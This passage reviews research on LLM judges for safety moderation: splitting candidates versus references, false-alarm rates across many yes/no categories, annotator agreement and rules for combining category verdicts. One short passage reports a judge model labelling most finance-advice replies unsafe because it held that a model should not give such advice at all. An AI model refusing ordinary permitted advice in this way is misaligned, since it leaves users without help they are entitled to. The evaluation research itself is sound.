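*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the effect of splitting depends on which text the judge splits. The judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the reference supports the candidate fully, partially or not at all. A candidate that is correct but omits part of the reference counts as partially supported.

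Zhang compared four prompts, each needing only one call. In the first, the judge splits the candidate into claims and checks each against the reference. In the second, the judge gets a rubric that mentions correctness and completeness, and is instructed not to split anything. In the third, the judge splits the reference into parts and checks whether the candidate covers each one. In the fourth, the judge splits both the candidate and the reference.

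These are the percentage accuracies on ASQA, a dataset of questions whose full answer has several parts. Half of the 400 candidates are exact copies of the reference, and half contain only some of the short answers a full reply needs.

| Judge | Candidate split | Holistic rubric | Reference split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | not tested | not tested |
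| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |

Judges scored 7.25 to 15.5 points lower than with the holistic rubric when they split the candidate, and 12.5 to 21.3 points higher when they split the reference. A judge that called everything "fully supported" would score 50%, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini scored barely higher than that when they split the candidate. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate, compared with 46.5% under the rubric and 87% when it split the reference.

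One of the questions, about when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started, shows why. The reference gives 28 July 1923 for the start of construction and 26 October 1928 for the start of work on the arch. The candidate gives only the first date. A judge that splits the candidate into claims gets one claim, finds it in the reference, and returns "supported". A judge that splits the reference gets a list of two items to look for in the candidate and finds that the second is missing.

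Telling the judge to look for omissions did not work as well as giving it the list. When Zhang reworded the first prompt to ask explicitly for completeness, Opus 4.6 stayed at 78% on a sample of 50 candidates, while three versions of the holistic rubric scored between 88% and 94% on the same sample. On ASQA, doing both kinds of splitting was less accurate than splitting only the reference.

A policy's categories resemble the split reference. They come from outside the reply, so the judge has to consider privacy even if nothing in the reply suggests it. This is an inference, because Zhang didn't test any safety policies. The resemblance is also incomplete, because the errors in ASQA are omissions, which a judge can't find by examining only what an answer contains. The leaked diagnosis, by contrast, is stated in the toothache reply. A judge that split the reply into statements could check the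 dose, the diagnosis and the insult against the policy one by one.

Zhang's results on TruthfulQA fit this objection. The bad candidates were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference, so the error was always in the text. Splitting the candidate was at least as accurate as the holistic rubric for all four judges, and significantly more accurate for two. A list of the reply's statements might therefore work about as well as a list of categories for violations that a reply states openly. The categories should have the advantage when no single statement is a violation. For example, one sentence might name a patient and another mention "his hepatitis", or a reply might fail to tell someone who has taken an overdose to get help.

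### The same verdicts under different labels

Zhang also relabelled 60 of the candidates by hand, using a looser standard. Nine labels changed, all on ASQA candidates that were correct but incomplete. One candidate gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment, while the reference also covered its earlier passage. Its label changed from "partially supported" to "supported".

Those nine changes reversed the order of the designs. Under the original labels, Opus 4.6 got 53 of the 60 right when it split the candidate, 55 with the holistic rubric and 59 when it split the reference. Under the new labels, it got 54, 52 and 50. The order also reversed for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. The verdicts were identical under both sets of labels, so the labels alone caused the reversal. However, splitting the candidate and using the holistic rubric differ by only one or two candidates, and a single person assigned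 the labels, possibly after seeing the judges' answers.

A demanding list can also make a judge flag too many outputs. In another test, two Claude models answered 50 ASQA questions. The answers were labeled complete, although Zhang hadn't verified that they were. The judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of them. In moderation, the equivalent would be an overly broad category, such as Meta's Specialized Advice in a clinic's chatbot.

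### Why the results conflict

The legal study and RAND's disagree largely because their human labels measured different things. In each, the winning design asked the judge for the same kind of assessment the experts had given. The legal experts assessed requirements and accuracy separately, and DeCE won. RAND's experts gave overall scores, and its single rubrics for essays and HarmBench used the original graders' wording. Zhang's 60 candidates are the only direct proof that changing the labels can reverse a ranking, because everything else stayed the same.

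The human scores may also be flawed. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, found that even checklist items that correlated weakly with human scores often matched criteria people had written. They take this as a sign that human evaluation may be inconsistent. If people say a criterion matters but don't apply it when scoring, a judge that does apply it will look inaccurate.

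A checklist's accuracy also depends on what its items are based on, not only on whether a person or a model wrote them. A language model drafted the criteria in both the legal study and RAND's, but it worked from an expert's answer to the particular question in the legal study and from a general rubric in RAND's. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result for code, where rubrics written for each question far outperformed generic ones.

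*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for long research reports, comes closest to isolating this factor. It built up the judge's instructions in stages and compared the resulting scores with those of human experts. Correlation was fairly high when the judge gave an overall assessment, lower when the rubric was divided into many fine-grained items, and highest when the judge also had expert guidance on each task. So a fine-grained list could be less or more accurate than an overall judgment, depending on whether the judge had guidance in applying it.

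The effect of what gets split is harder to assess, because only Zhang's study varied it while holding the rest constant. RAND used criteria decomposition on two benchmarks and a list of items on the other two, so its results can't show which method would have done better on the same material. A moderation policy is more like the list of items, because its categories are already written, each has a yes/no answer, and nobody needs to invent subcriteria or tune weights. With that method, RAND found mixed results on one benchmark and a small loss on the other, which is much less discouraging than the HarmBench figures.

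Which errors matter also depends on how the scores are used. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) splits the relevance of a search result into four criteria. The judge gave higher scores than people did, but its ranking of search systems was almost identical to theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Uniform leniency doesn't change a ranking, but it would make a count of privacy breaches too low for every model.

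If the clinic's reviewers label replies only as safe or unsafe, finding secondary violations doesn't raise a checklist's measured accuracy, but any false alarm on an acceptable reply lowers it. To measure whether the checklist finds secondary violations, the reviewers have to label each category.

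## How many yes/no questions produce false alarms

If a single yes makes an output unsafe, a checklist can raise many false alarms even when each question on it rarely does.

### From one category to fifteen

Take a reply that violates nothing, and let aᵢ be the probability that the judge wrongly answers yes for category i. The reply passes only if the judge answers no every time. If errors on different categories are independent, the probabilities of the correct answers multiply, and the false-positive rate of the whole checklist is

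F = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ).

The table gives F when every category has the same false-positive rate. The clinic's policy has four categories and NVIDIA's has twenty-three.

| Rate per category | 4 categories | 15 categories | 23 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| 2% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 37.2% |

In practice the rates differ, and one bad category can cause most of the false alarms. If fourteen categories have a rate of 0.5% and the fifteenth has a rate of 10%, F is 16.1%. For a clinic's chatbot, Meta's Specialized Advice could easily be that category. The formula also covers ShieldGemma's rule of taking the highest category score, because the highest score exceeds a threshold exactly when at least one score does.

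Errors in different categories may not be independent, but F, the share of acceptable replies that get at least one false flag, is always at least the largest single rate and at most the sum of the rates. Suppose a judge checks 10,000 acceptable replies for fifteen categories, with a false-positive rate of 1% on each. It makes 100 false flags per category, or 1,500 in total. If they all fall on the same 100 replies, F is 1%. If no reply gets more than one, F is 15%. Independent errors give 14.0%, close to the 15% maximum.

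A small overlap between false alarms lowers the combined rate only slightly. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each of two safety monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. Together they flagged 1.8%, close to the 2% they would have flagged with no overlap. About 20 prompts triggered both monitors, compared with an expected one if their errors had been independent. A single judge's false alarms on different categories might overlap more, especially in a batched checklist, where one mistaken yes could make another more likely.

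F matters when the judge's answers are used to block outputs. The accuracy of a count of privacy breaches depends only on the judge's errors about privacy, so adding other questions doesn't affect it unless they change the judge's answers about privacy.

The formula also doesn't prove that a single verdict raises fewer false alarms than a checklist, because a judge that gives one verdict on a fifteen-category policy can still wrongly flag a violation of any category. Only measurement can show whether it does so less often.

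### When violations are rare

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's replies violate the policy. A checklist catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 14%, while a single verdict catches 85% with a false-positive rate of 2%. These figures are illustrative, not measured. For 10,000 replies, they give:

| | Checklist | Single verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Violating replies flagged, out of 100 | 95 | 85 |
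| Acceptable replies flagged, out of 9,900 | 1,386 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 6.4% | 30.0% |

The checklist catches ten more bad replies and raises 1,188 more false alarms. In general, if π is the share of replies that violate the policy and R is recall,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Precision depends heavily on π. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that about 8% of real user queries are malicious. If 8% of replies were violations, the checklist's flags would be right 37% of the time and the single verdict's flags 79%. On a test set that is half unsafe, as GuardZoo roughly is, the figures would be 87% and 98%. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would therefore hardly notice the problem.

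*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, expresses this as a required ratio of recall to false-positive rate. At 1% prevalence, the ratio must be at least 99 for at least half of flags to be right. It is about 7 for the checklist and 43 for the single verdict. To reach 99 with 95% recall, a checklist would need a false-positive rate below 0.96%. If the false alarms were spread evenly over fifteen categories, each category could produce only about six per 10,000 acceptable replies.

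Real AI checkers can do much worse than this. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that verify citations. If 2% of citations were bad, GPT-5.1's flags would be right only 4.0% of the time, about twice as often as flags placed at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected fewer bad citations, but its flags would be right 9.3% of the time because it raised far fewer false alarms.

False alarms also inflate estimates of how common violations are. The illustrative checklist flags 14.8% of replies when only 1% are bad. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the judge's error rates on human-labelled examples and adjusting for them. Here the adjustment is

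true share = (flagged share − F) / (R − F),

which gives the correct 1%. But if the developer estimated F as 13% instead of 14%, the answer would be 2.2%, and with an estimate of 15% it would be negative. The adjustment works badly for rare violations unless the developer knows F very precisely.

### Does naming a category make the judge find it?

So far we have assumed that the judge's error rates are fixed, but the question could raise them. People in surveys tend to agree with whatever statement the question contains, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. A judge with the same bias would wrongly report privacy breaches because it was asked about privacy.

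*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on legal texts. A neutral prompt offered two options, such as "valid" and "void", and a yes/no prompt asked about the first option ("Is this clause valid?"). In English, all five models endorsed the first option less often when asked a yes/no question about it. GPT-4o chose it 63% of the time with the neutral prompt and said yes to it 37% of the time with the yes/no prompt. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

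Braun concludes that in English the models prefer the word "no", whatever it means in context. The published counts don't really support this. A third version asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so "no" meant "valid", the first option in the neutral prompt. GPT-4o answered no 1,476 times, but it would have needed 2,129 to match its neutral answers. The other four models also said no less often than their neutral answers implied. With both wordings, the models moved away from the first option. A preference for whichever option comes first in the neutral prompt could explain some of that. But on this evidence, naming something in a question did not make the models more likely to affirm it.

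Newer models vary a great deal in their bias on yes/no questions. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) collected 1.35 million answers from ten frontier models on twenty moral dilemmas. By varying the question's wording, the order of the options and the answer labels, Huang separated a preference for the word "yes" or "no" from a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes. Each preference is scored from −1 to +1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned off strongly preferred "no" (−0.70) and had almost no preference about affirming. GPT-5.6 Luna with no reasoning showed little preference between "yes" and "no", but it leaned towards affirming (+0.42) when the answers had neutral labels such as A and B.

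Luna's result suggests that replacing yes and no with neutral codes could produce more false alarms. However, moral dilemmas are often hard to decide, and this bias should matter much less for a plainly harmless reply. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that some models strongly favour yes and others strongly favour no, so a developer can't assume which answer a model will favour.

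Models can be too lenient or too harsh when they assess work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had fourteen models check feedback on students' Python programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other model. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) used a different programming task and found that models often rejected correct code.

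The examples in a prompt can also shift a judge's verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge that saw mostly "yes" examples accepted 29.5 percentage points more answers than the human consensus on one dataset and 19.5 points more on another. Mostly "no" examples had no matching effect. The experiment used only one yes-heavy set of examples per dataset. Because "yes" meant an answer was acceptable, the result doesn't show whether similar examples would increase false alarms on a moderation checklist or make the judge more lenient.

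In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), every model tested flagged fewer randomly chosen posts from the social network Bluesky when detailed rules were added to the policy. Adding the reasons for the rules also made most models flag less. This suggests that naming rules does not always cause overflagging.

Some false alarms come from asking the wrong question. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares AI judges with human labels of factual correctness. When the judges were asked about faithfulness, they often marked correct answers as hallucinated. When they were asked about factual correctness instead, false alarms made up a smaller share of nearly every judge's errors. The clinic would have a similar problem if it asked the judge whether a reply mentions a patient but its reviewers labelled only disclosures of sensitive information.

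### Separate questions against one list

A direct test would run the same guard model on acceptable replies, first with one general prompt and then with a separate prompt for each category, and compare the false-positive rates. Nobody appears to have published one. ShieldGemma's heavy flagging on GuardZoo isn't clear evidence either way, because it's unclear whether the researchers used one prompt per category.

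The closest comparison uses photographs. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, asked two sizes of the model Qwen3-VL which of 80 everyday objects appear in each picture. One method gave the model the whole list and asked it to name the objects present. Another asked a separate yes/no question about every object. A third used list prompts to find candidates, then asked a yes/no question about each candidate. Their precision and recall figures imply these results for every 100 labels that truly apply:

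| Method | Correct labels, 8B model | False labels, 8B model | Correct labels, 30B model | False labels, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list prompt | 95 | 50 | 94 | 38 |
| Separate yes/no questions | 92 | 29 | 91 | 27 |
| List prompts, then yes/no checks | 89 | 17 | 88 | 12 |

Separate questions produced far fewer false labels than the list prompt but missed slightly more true ones. Xie and colleagues explain that when a model writes a list, each label depends on the earlier ones, so it may add "bus" to a street scene because buses and streets often occur together in text. The model listed too many labels in this test, but a moderation judge may end its list too early.

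The result is a good reason not to assume that separate questions always cause overflagging. But the test used pictures of common objects, where the correct answer to many questions is yes. Most chatbot replies violate nothing, and the test doesn't show how often 80 questions would produce at least one false alarm on such a reply.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) compared separate yes/no queries with one structured answer for labels such as "joyful" and "political", and the results were mixed. With an 8-billion-parameter model, separate queries raised F1 for "sad" from 0.772 to 0.789 but lowered it for "negative" from 0.911 to 0.903. F1 scores alone don't show whether misses or false alarms changed.

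The clinic could test the effect of naming a category by adding a decoy question about something its replies never contain, such as instructions for forging banknotes, and counting the yes answers. Every yes would be a false alarm that the judge would not have raised without the question.

### Stricter thresholds

If the judge produces a score for each category, the developer can require a higher score before flagging. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall false-positive rate by the number of categories. To keep F at or below 2% with fifteen categories, each category gets

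0.02 / 15 = 0.133%.

This works however the errors are related, because F can't exceed the sum of the rates. The Šidák correction inverts the formula for independent errors and allows slightly more. As *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes, it relies on that independence, while Bonferroni doesn't. For fifteen categories, Šidák gives

1 − (1 − 0.02)^(1/15) = 0.135%.

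Both corrections reduce recall. Suppose a category's scores follow two normal curves of equal width, one for violating replies and one for acceptable ones, so that d′ stays the same as the threshold moves. A check that finds 95% of violations at a false-positive rate of 1% would find about 83% at 0.133%. A check that starts at 80% would fall to about 57%. The harder categories lose the most recall, and these may include the secondary violations the checklist was supposed to catch.

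The false-alarm allowance doesn't have to be split equally. With four categories and a total of 2%, the clinic could allow 1.1% for self-harm, where a miss could be fatal, and 0.3% for each of the others.

The clinic can set the thresholds more directly by running the whole checklist on replies that reviewers have labelled acceptable, measuring F, and adjusting the thresholds until F is low enough. Because F reflects any overlap between false alarms, the thresholds may be looser than Bonferroni's. This method requires a lot of data, however. At a false-positive rate of 0.133%, a category would produce only about one false alarm in 1,000 acceptable replies. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.133%, the clinic would need roughly 2,250 acceptable replies with no false alarms.

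Some judges have no threshold to adjust. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that many commercial moderation services return a decision without a score. If a judge writes yes or no, the developer may be able to use the probability of "yes" as a score, as ShieldGemma does.

### Quoted evidence and a second look

Another remedy is to require the judge to quote the reply with every yes. A program can reject quotations that don't appear in the reply, which would catch invented evidence. It wouldn't catch a real quotation cited under the wrong category, such as the dangerous dose cited as self-harm. A strict quotation rule would also miss violations that no single passage shows.

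Asking a judge to explain more can make it more critical. Jin and Chen gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for a short explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and corrected code whenever the answer was no. The more demanding prompts led to higher rates of misjudgment. But the prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a judge has to find evidence first.

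An instruction such as "Quote the sentence that reveals another patient's information" presupposes that there is one, and models don't always reject false presuppositions. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a GPT model rejected them 84% of the time and a Mistral model only 2.4% of the time. A safer prompt would tell the judge to quote the relevant passage if there is one and answer no otherwise.

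Rechecking only the replies or categories that the judge has already flagged can remove false alarms but can't recover anything the first check missed, so recall can only stay the same or fall. In the image test, the 8-billion-parameter model produced 29 false labels with separate questions alone and 17 with the two-stage method, while its correct labels fell from 92 to 89. Some of that gain came from clearer descriptions of the objects, although Xie and colleagues found that a plain two-stage version also beat separate questions for nearly all categories.

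For the illustrative checklist, a second check that removed 80% of the false alarms and 5% of the correct flags would lower recall from 95% to about 90% and F from 14% to 2.8%. It would raise the share of flags that are right from 6% to 25%. However, Rao and Callison-Burch found that different judges often make the same mistakes, so a second check may remove fewer false alarms. If it removed only 20% of them and still removed 5% of the correct flags, the share of flags that are right would rise to just 7.5%.

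## How category verdicts conflict and how they are combined

A judge that gives several answers about one reply can give answers that conflict, and the remedy depends on the cause.

The same passage may fall under two categories. Suppose a user tells the clinic's chatbot that he wants to die, and it tells him how many paracetamol tablets would kill him. That reply is both dangerous medical advice and an instruction for self-harm, so counting violated categories gives two violations for one act.

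Reviewers may also agree that a reply is unsafe but disagree about why. One might mark the toothache reply only for the dose and another only for the leaked diagnosis, so each correctly identifies one violation but misses the other.

A judge's overall verdict can contradict its category answers. It might answer "no" to all four categories and still call the reply unsafe, or answer "yes" to privacy and still call the reply safe.

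### Overlap and double counting

Harm categories often overlap in safety datasets. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label about 100,000 distinct question-answer pairs under fourteen harm categories. The labels for discrimination and hate speech had a correlation of 0.408. Even "Violence" correlated with "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior", because the violence category includes indirect forms such as incitement. A correlation doesn't prove that two definitions overlap, though, since some replies contain two separate problems.

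Overlap between categories is harder to resolve when the categories are not defined. According to *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), the WildGuard taxonomy has only names and counts for categories such as private information and cyberattacks. If a reply explains how to steal someone's medical records, annotators have no published definitions to consult when deciding whether it belongs in one category or both.

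Rubric writers have developed tests for redundant criteria. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests removing a criterion and asking whether that changes what the rubric evaluates or only how it allocates points. Related criteria can still be distinct, as with "code compiles" and "passes tests". *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) rejects a new item if existing ones cover at least 70% of its meaning. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) forbids two criteria from penalising the same error.

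The effect of double counting depends on how the developer uses the answers. If one yes is enough to block a reply, a second yes for the same act changes nothing. But suppose a training reward subtracts one point per violated category, and the clinic has split privacy into "personal data" and "patient confidentiality". The reward then drops by two points for a leaked diagnosis but only one for a dangerous dose. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes the same problem in rubrics with equal weights, where overlapping criteria give repeated credit for one property.

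Similar categories are sometimes worth keeping separate. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) removes only exact duplicates from its rubrics, partly because several independently written criteria on the same point may indicate that it is important. That reason is weaker for a safety policy, where the developer can give an important category more weight. A better reason to keep two categories is that they require different responses. The suicidal user needs a crisis line as well as a correction, so the clinic should keep both labels. To avoid counting one violation twice, it could have the judge quote the passage behind each yes and treat two flags on the same passage as one violation.

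### Do people agree less on the category?

One would expect annotators to agree less on categories than on the overall verdict, because a list of categories offers more ways to disagree than a choice between safe and unsafe, but published figures rarely allow a direct comparison. In BeaverTails, crowdworkers agreed on the safe/unsafe label 81.68% of the time. Since about 55% of the labels were "unsafe", that is roughly 0.63 after correction for chance. NVIDIA's dataset Aegis 2.0 reports about 74% agreement overall, without separating agreement on the safe/unsafe label from agreement on categories.

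*SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, reports agreement on harmfulness and agreement on category separately. Two annotators judged the same 500 prompts, and their Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.820 on whether a prompt was harmful. On the 291 prompts that both considered harmful and that came with a proposed category, κ was 0.839 on whether the category fitted. There was therefore no sign of lower agreement on categories, but the annotators only confirmed or rejected one proposed category per prompt. That is easier than choosing from a list, and it wouldn't reveal a second violation.

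When annotators can apply many labels, agreement varies by label. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) has 49 codes for risks in conversations with AI companions, and several can apply to one turn. The median Krippendorff's α was 0.76, but α for compulsive return behaviour was only 0.53. The researchers could not estimate α for 13 codes because the final data contained no confirmed cases of them.

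People also disagree about whether hard cases are safe or unsafe. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified. Annotators reached a κ of only 0.55, and 27.5% of the prompts got a different label from their original one in WildGuardMix. These prompts were deliberately borderline, so the rate for ordinary prompts should be lower. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models also gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of BeaverTails samples.

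Some of this disagreement is about what "unsafe" means. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six AI judges whether replies were safe, without human reference answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by calling most replies about subjects such as finance unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. A clinic could settle whether a model should give such advice with one line in its policy.

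The same study shows why raw agreement can mislead. The researchers translated the replies into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdict changed. On the advice questions, Command-A's safety verdicts matched 98.67% of the time, but α was only 0.09. The judge gave nearly every reply the same verdict, so most of the matches would have occurred by chance. Raw agreement can mislead in the same way for any rare category.

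Agreement on sets of labels also depends on how it is calculated. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) distinguishes treating each label as a separate yes/no question from treating the whole set as one value. Suppose one reviewer marks the toothache reply for medical advice and privacy, and another marks it for medical advice and harassment. They agree on two of the four categories, so agreement is 50% by category. It is 0% if the whole sets must match and 100% if one shared label is enough.

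Reducing each annotator's labels to one primary label can hide a lot of agreement. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), two annotators chose the same primary emotion for 42% of texts but shared at least one label on 62%. The study covered emotions rather than rule violations, but safety reviewers who can name only one problem per reply could easily appear to agree less than they do.

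### Aegis 2.0 and the random tie-break

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built a dataset of 34,248 prompts and conversations. Its taxonomy has twelve core harm categories, nine finer ones, "Other" and "Needs Caution". Twelve annotators worked on the human-labelled part, and at least three labelled each item.

The instructions told annotators to select "the minimum set of category(s) the text belongs to", but to use three or four labels if the text needed them. This is a reasonable way to limit double counting, but an annotator may interpret "minimum" as permission to stop at the main violation.

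The researchers converted every harm category to "unsafe" before taking the majority vote. If one reviewer marks the toothache reply for medical advice, another for privacy and a third for harassment, the vote for "unsafe" is unanimous, even though each gave a different reason.

"Needs Caution" is for cases where the context doesn't make clear whether the text is safe. It was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-labelled examples, or 13%. Ghosh and colleagues counted these as safe in their experiments. Counting them as unsafe would have raised the unsafe share from 52% to 65%. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a similar middle tier, "Controversial", which developers can enforce or ignore. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) splits the middle tier into "warn" and "review", so that the label indicates what to do next.

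Aegis 2.0 uses a primary category only in a chart of how common each harm is. The primary category is the one that the most annotators selected, with ties broken at random. Random tie-breaking is harmless in a chart because it doesn't systematically favour any category. A second chart counts every category that at least one annotator selected.

Recording only a primary category would cause trouble in an answer key. If the three reviewers each name a different violation in the toothache reply, the result is a three-way tie. A judge that answers "dangerous medical advice" will be marked wrong two times out of three, even though the dose is dangerous. A judge that lists all three violations gets one correct label and two apparent false alarms.

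Suppose that 20 of 100 unsafe replies contain two real violations with tied votes. A judge that always names one real violation would score about 90%, because its choice would differ from the recorded label in about half of the 20 ties. A better judge couldn't recover those ten points, and the score would treat them the same as ten invented violations. A developer can avoid this by keeping every category with enough votes, or by sending disagreements to a person. *SalamahBench* sent its 45 disagreements to a person, and *Guarding with Judgment* also uses adjudication.

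Ghosh and colleagues used a different rule for the model-written responses in unsafe conversations. Three language models voted on whether each response was safe or unsafe, and the final category list was the union of the models' lists. A union helps preserve secondary violations. Suppose each model finds a real violation 60% of the time and wrongly names a given category 5% of the time, with independent errors. The union would contain 94% of the real violations but wrongly include that category 14% of the time. Requiring two votes would lower these figures to 65% and 0.7%.

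Merging categories can also make a judge look better than it is. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Ghosh and colleagues grouped related categories and accepted any label in the right group, so "Profanity" counted as correct for a sexual text. Accuracy under this scoring was 92.08%. The scoring avoids penalizing the judge for overlapping definitions, but it doesn't show whether the judge found every violation.

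### When the judge contradicts its own overall verdict

*TrustJudge* (2025) defines a similar contradiction, where a judge gives one response a higher score than another but doesn't prefer it in a direct comparison. For a moderation checklist, a developer can remove the contradiction by calculating the overall verdict from the category answers instead of asking the judge for it. In BeaverTails, a question-answer pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of the fourteen categories.

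The separate verdict can still be useful as a check. A reply marked "unsafe" with four noes may contain a harm that the policy doesn't mention, such as advice to lie to an insurer. Aegis 2.0 labeled such cases "Other", and the annotators' free-text descriptions became its nine finer categories. A reply marked "safe" with a yes for privacy may contain a trivial breach, or the yes may be a false alarm. A developer who reads a sample of both kinds of reply will learn whether to change the policy or the prompt.

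### Five ways to combine the answers

Suppose the clinic adds profanity as a fifth category and has the judge score each category from 0 to 10. Reply A politely recommends a dangerous dose. Reply B contains slightly careless advice, a vague hint about another patient, a rude remark and a mild swear word. In the order medical advice, privacy, harassment, profanity and self-harm, the scores are:

- A: (9, 0, 0, 0, 0)
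- B: (4, 4, 4, 4, 0)

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Any yes, with 3 or more counting as yes | unsafe | unsafe |
| Highest severity, unsafe from 5 | 9, unsafe | 4, safe |
| Average with equal weights, unsafe from 3 | 1.8, safe | 3.2, unsafe |
| Veto for medical advice from 7, otherwise the average | unsafe | unsafe |
| Ranked list with medical advice above the other three | worse | better |

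The average passes the reply that could injure someone and blocks the one that is merely unpleasant. The highest-severity rule reverses the order.

Changing the weights doesn't really fix the average. If the other four categories share the remaining weight equally, medical advice needs more than 3/8 of the total before A scores worse than B. Each of the others then has less than 0.16, so a reply with a 9 for privacy and 0 for everything else would score about 1.4 and pass. Blocking a lone 9 in any category would require every weight to be at least 1/3, but five such weights add up to more than 1. Lowering the cutoff to 1.8 would work, but it would also block a reply that scored a trivial 2 on everything. The problem gets worse with a longer policy, since a single 9 among ten categories averages only 0.9.

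Verdicts on minor criteria may also be less reliable. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges grading research reports agreed less on the lowest-weighted criteria (κ = 0.477) than on those in the two higher weight bands (κ = 0.566 and 0.532).

The highest-severity rule, like ShieldGemma's maximum score, ignores every violation except the worst one, so (9, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (9, 9, 9, 0, 0) get the same score. It also requires scoring instructions that make a 6 for harassment as bad as a 6 for privacy. The "any yes" rule doesn't need a common scale, because each category can have its own threshold, but it produces more false alarms as categories are added.

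With a veto, a violation in certain categories fails the whole output, and the developer can average the rest. The clinic might give vetoes to self-harm and medical advice but treat profanity as a matter of style. Privacy would probably need a veto too, because politeness doesn't make up for leaking a diagnosis.

Another method is to rank the categories, compare two replies on the most important one, and move to the next only if they tie. This can give absurd results with severity scores, because a 1 for self-harm would outweigh a 10 for privacy. Ranking works better for choosing which category to record in a single field. If the clinic ranks self-harm first, then medical advice, privacy and harassment, the toothache reply is always labelled "dangerous medical advice" instead of getting a label picked at random.

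### What judges do without a rule

If the developer doesn't choose a combination rule, the judge may apply one without stating it. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of answers to simple problems in arithmetic and similar tasks. A program checked each answer on five criteria (correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word). In 1,345 of the 4,200 pairs, each answer was better than the other on at least one criterion, so neither wins without a rule for trade-offs.

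Six open-weight models chose a winner in 97% to 100% of the 849 conflicts in this comparison when asked which answer was better overall, with a tie allowed. In the main experiment, the models were given only which answer won each criterion, with instructions to return "underdetermined" for any conflict and not to use majority voting. They still chose a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, although they made no mistakes when one answer was at least as good on every criterion.

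The 81% comes from one model, GLM-4-9B, and the others were between 9% and 26%. Much of GLM's result looks like position bias. When the researchers swapped the two answers, GLM chose whichever came first both times in 766 of the conflicts. The six models together chose the same answer in both orders 577 times, and every one of those choices followed the forbidden majority vote, under which reply B's four small faults outweigh reply A's dangerous dose.

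These models had no reasoning mode, or ran with it turned off. Pan and colleagues tested three models with reasoning on, under an explicit rule, and found only two violations in 9,720 judgments. When the prompt gave the rule, GPT-6.1-sol, which read the full answers, never chose a winner in 400 presentations of a conflict. Without the rule, it chose a winner 176 times, and in 119 of those it didn't state the trade-off. The output format changed along with the instruction, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

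A rule for combining verdicts can't correct wrong answers about the individual criteria. The researchers also used 23 pairs of ordinary chatbot responses on which four human raters had all found the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and Qwen3.5-9B in 25 of 29. Both models had applied the rule correctly, but their assessments of the criteria differed from those of the human raters. Similarly, an "any yes" rule can't block a leaked diagnosis if the judge answered "no" to the privacy question.

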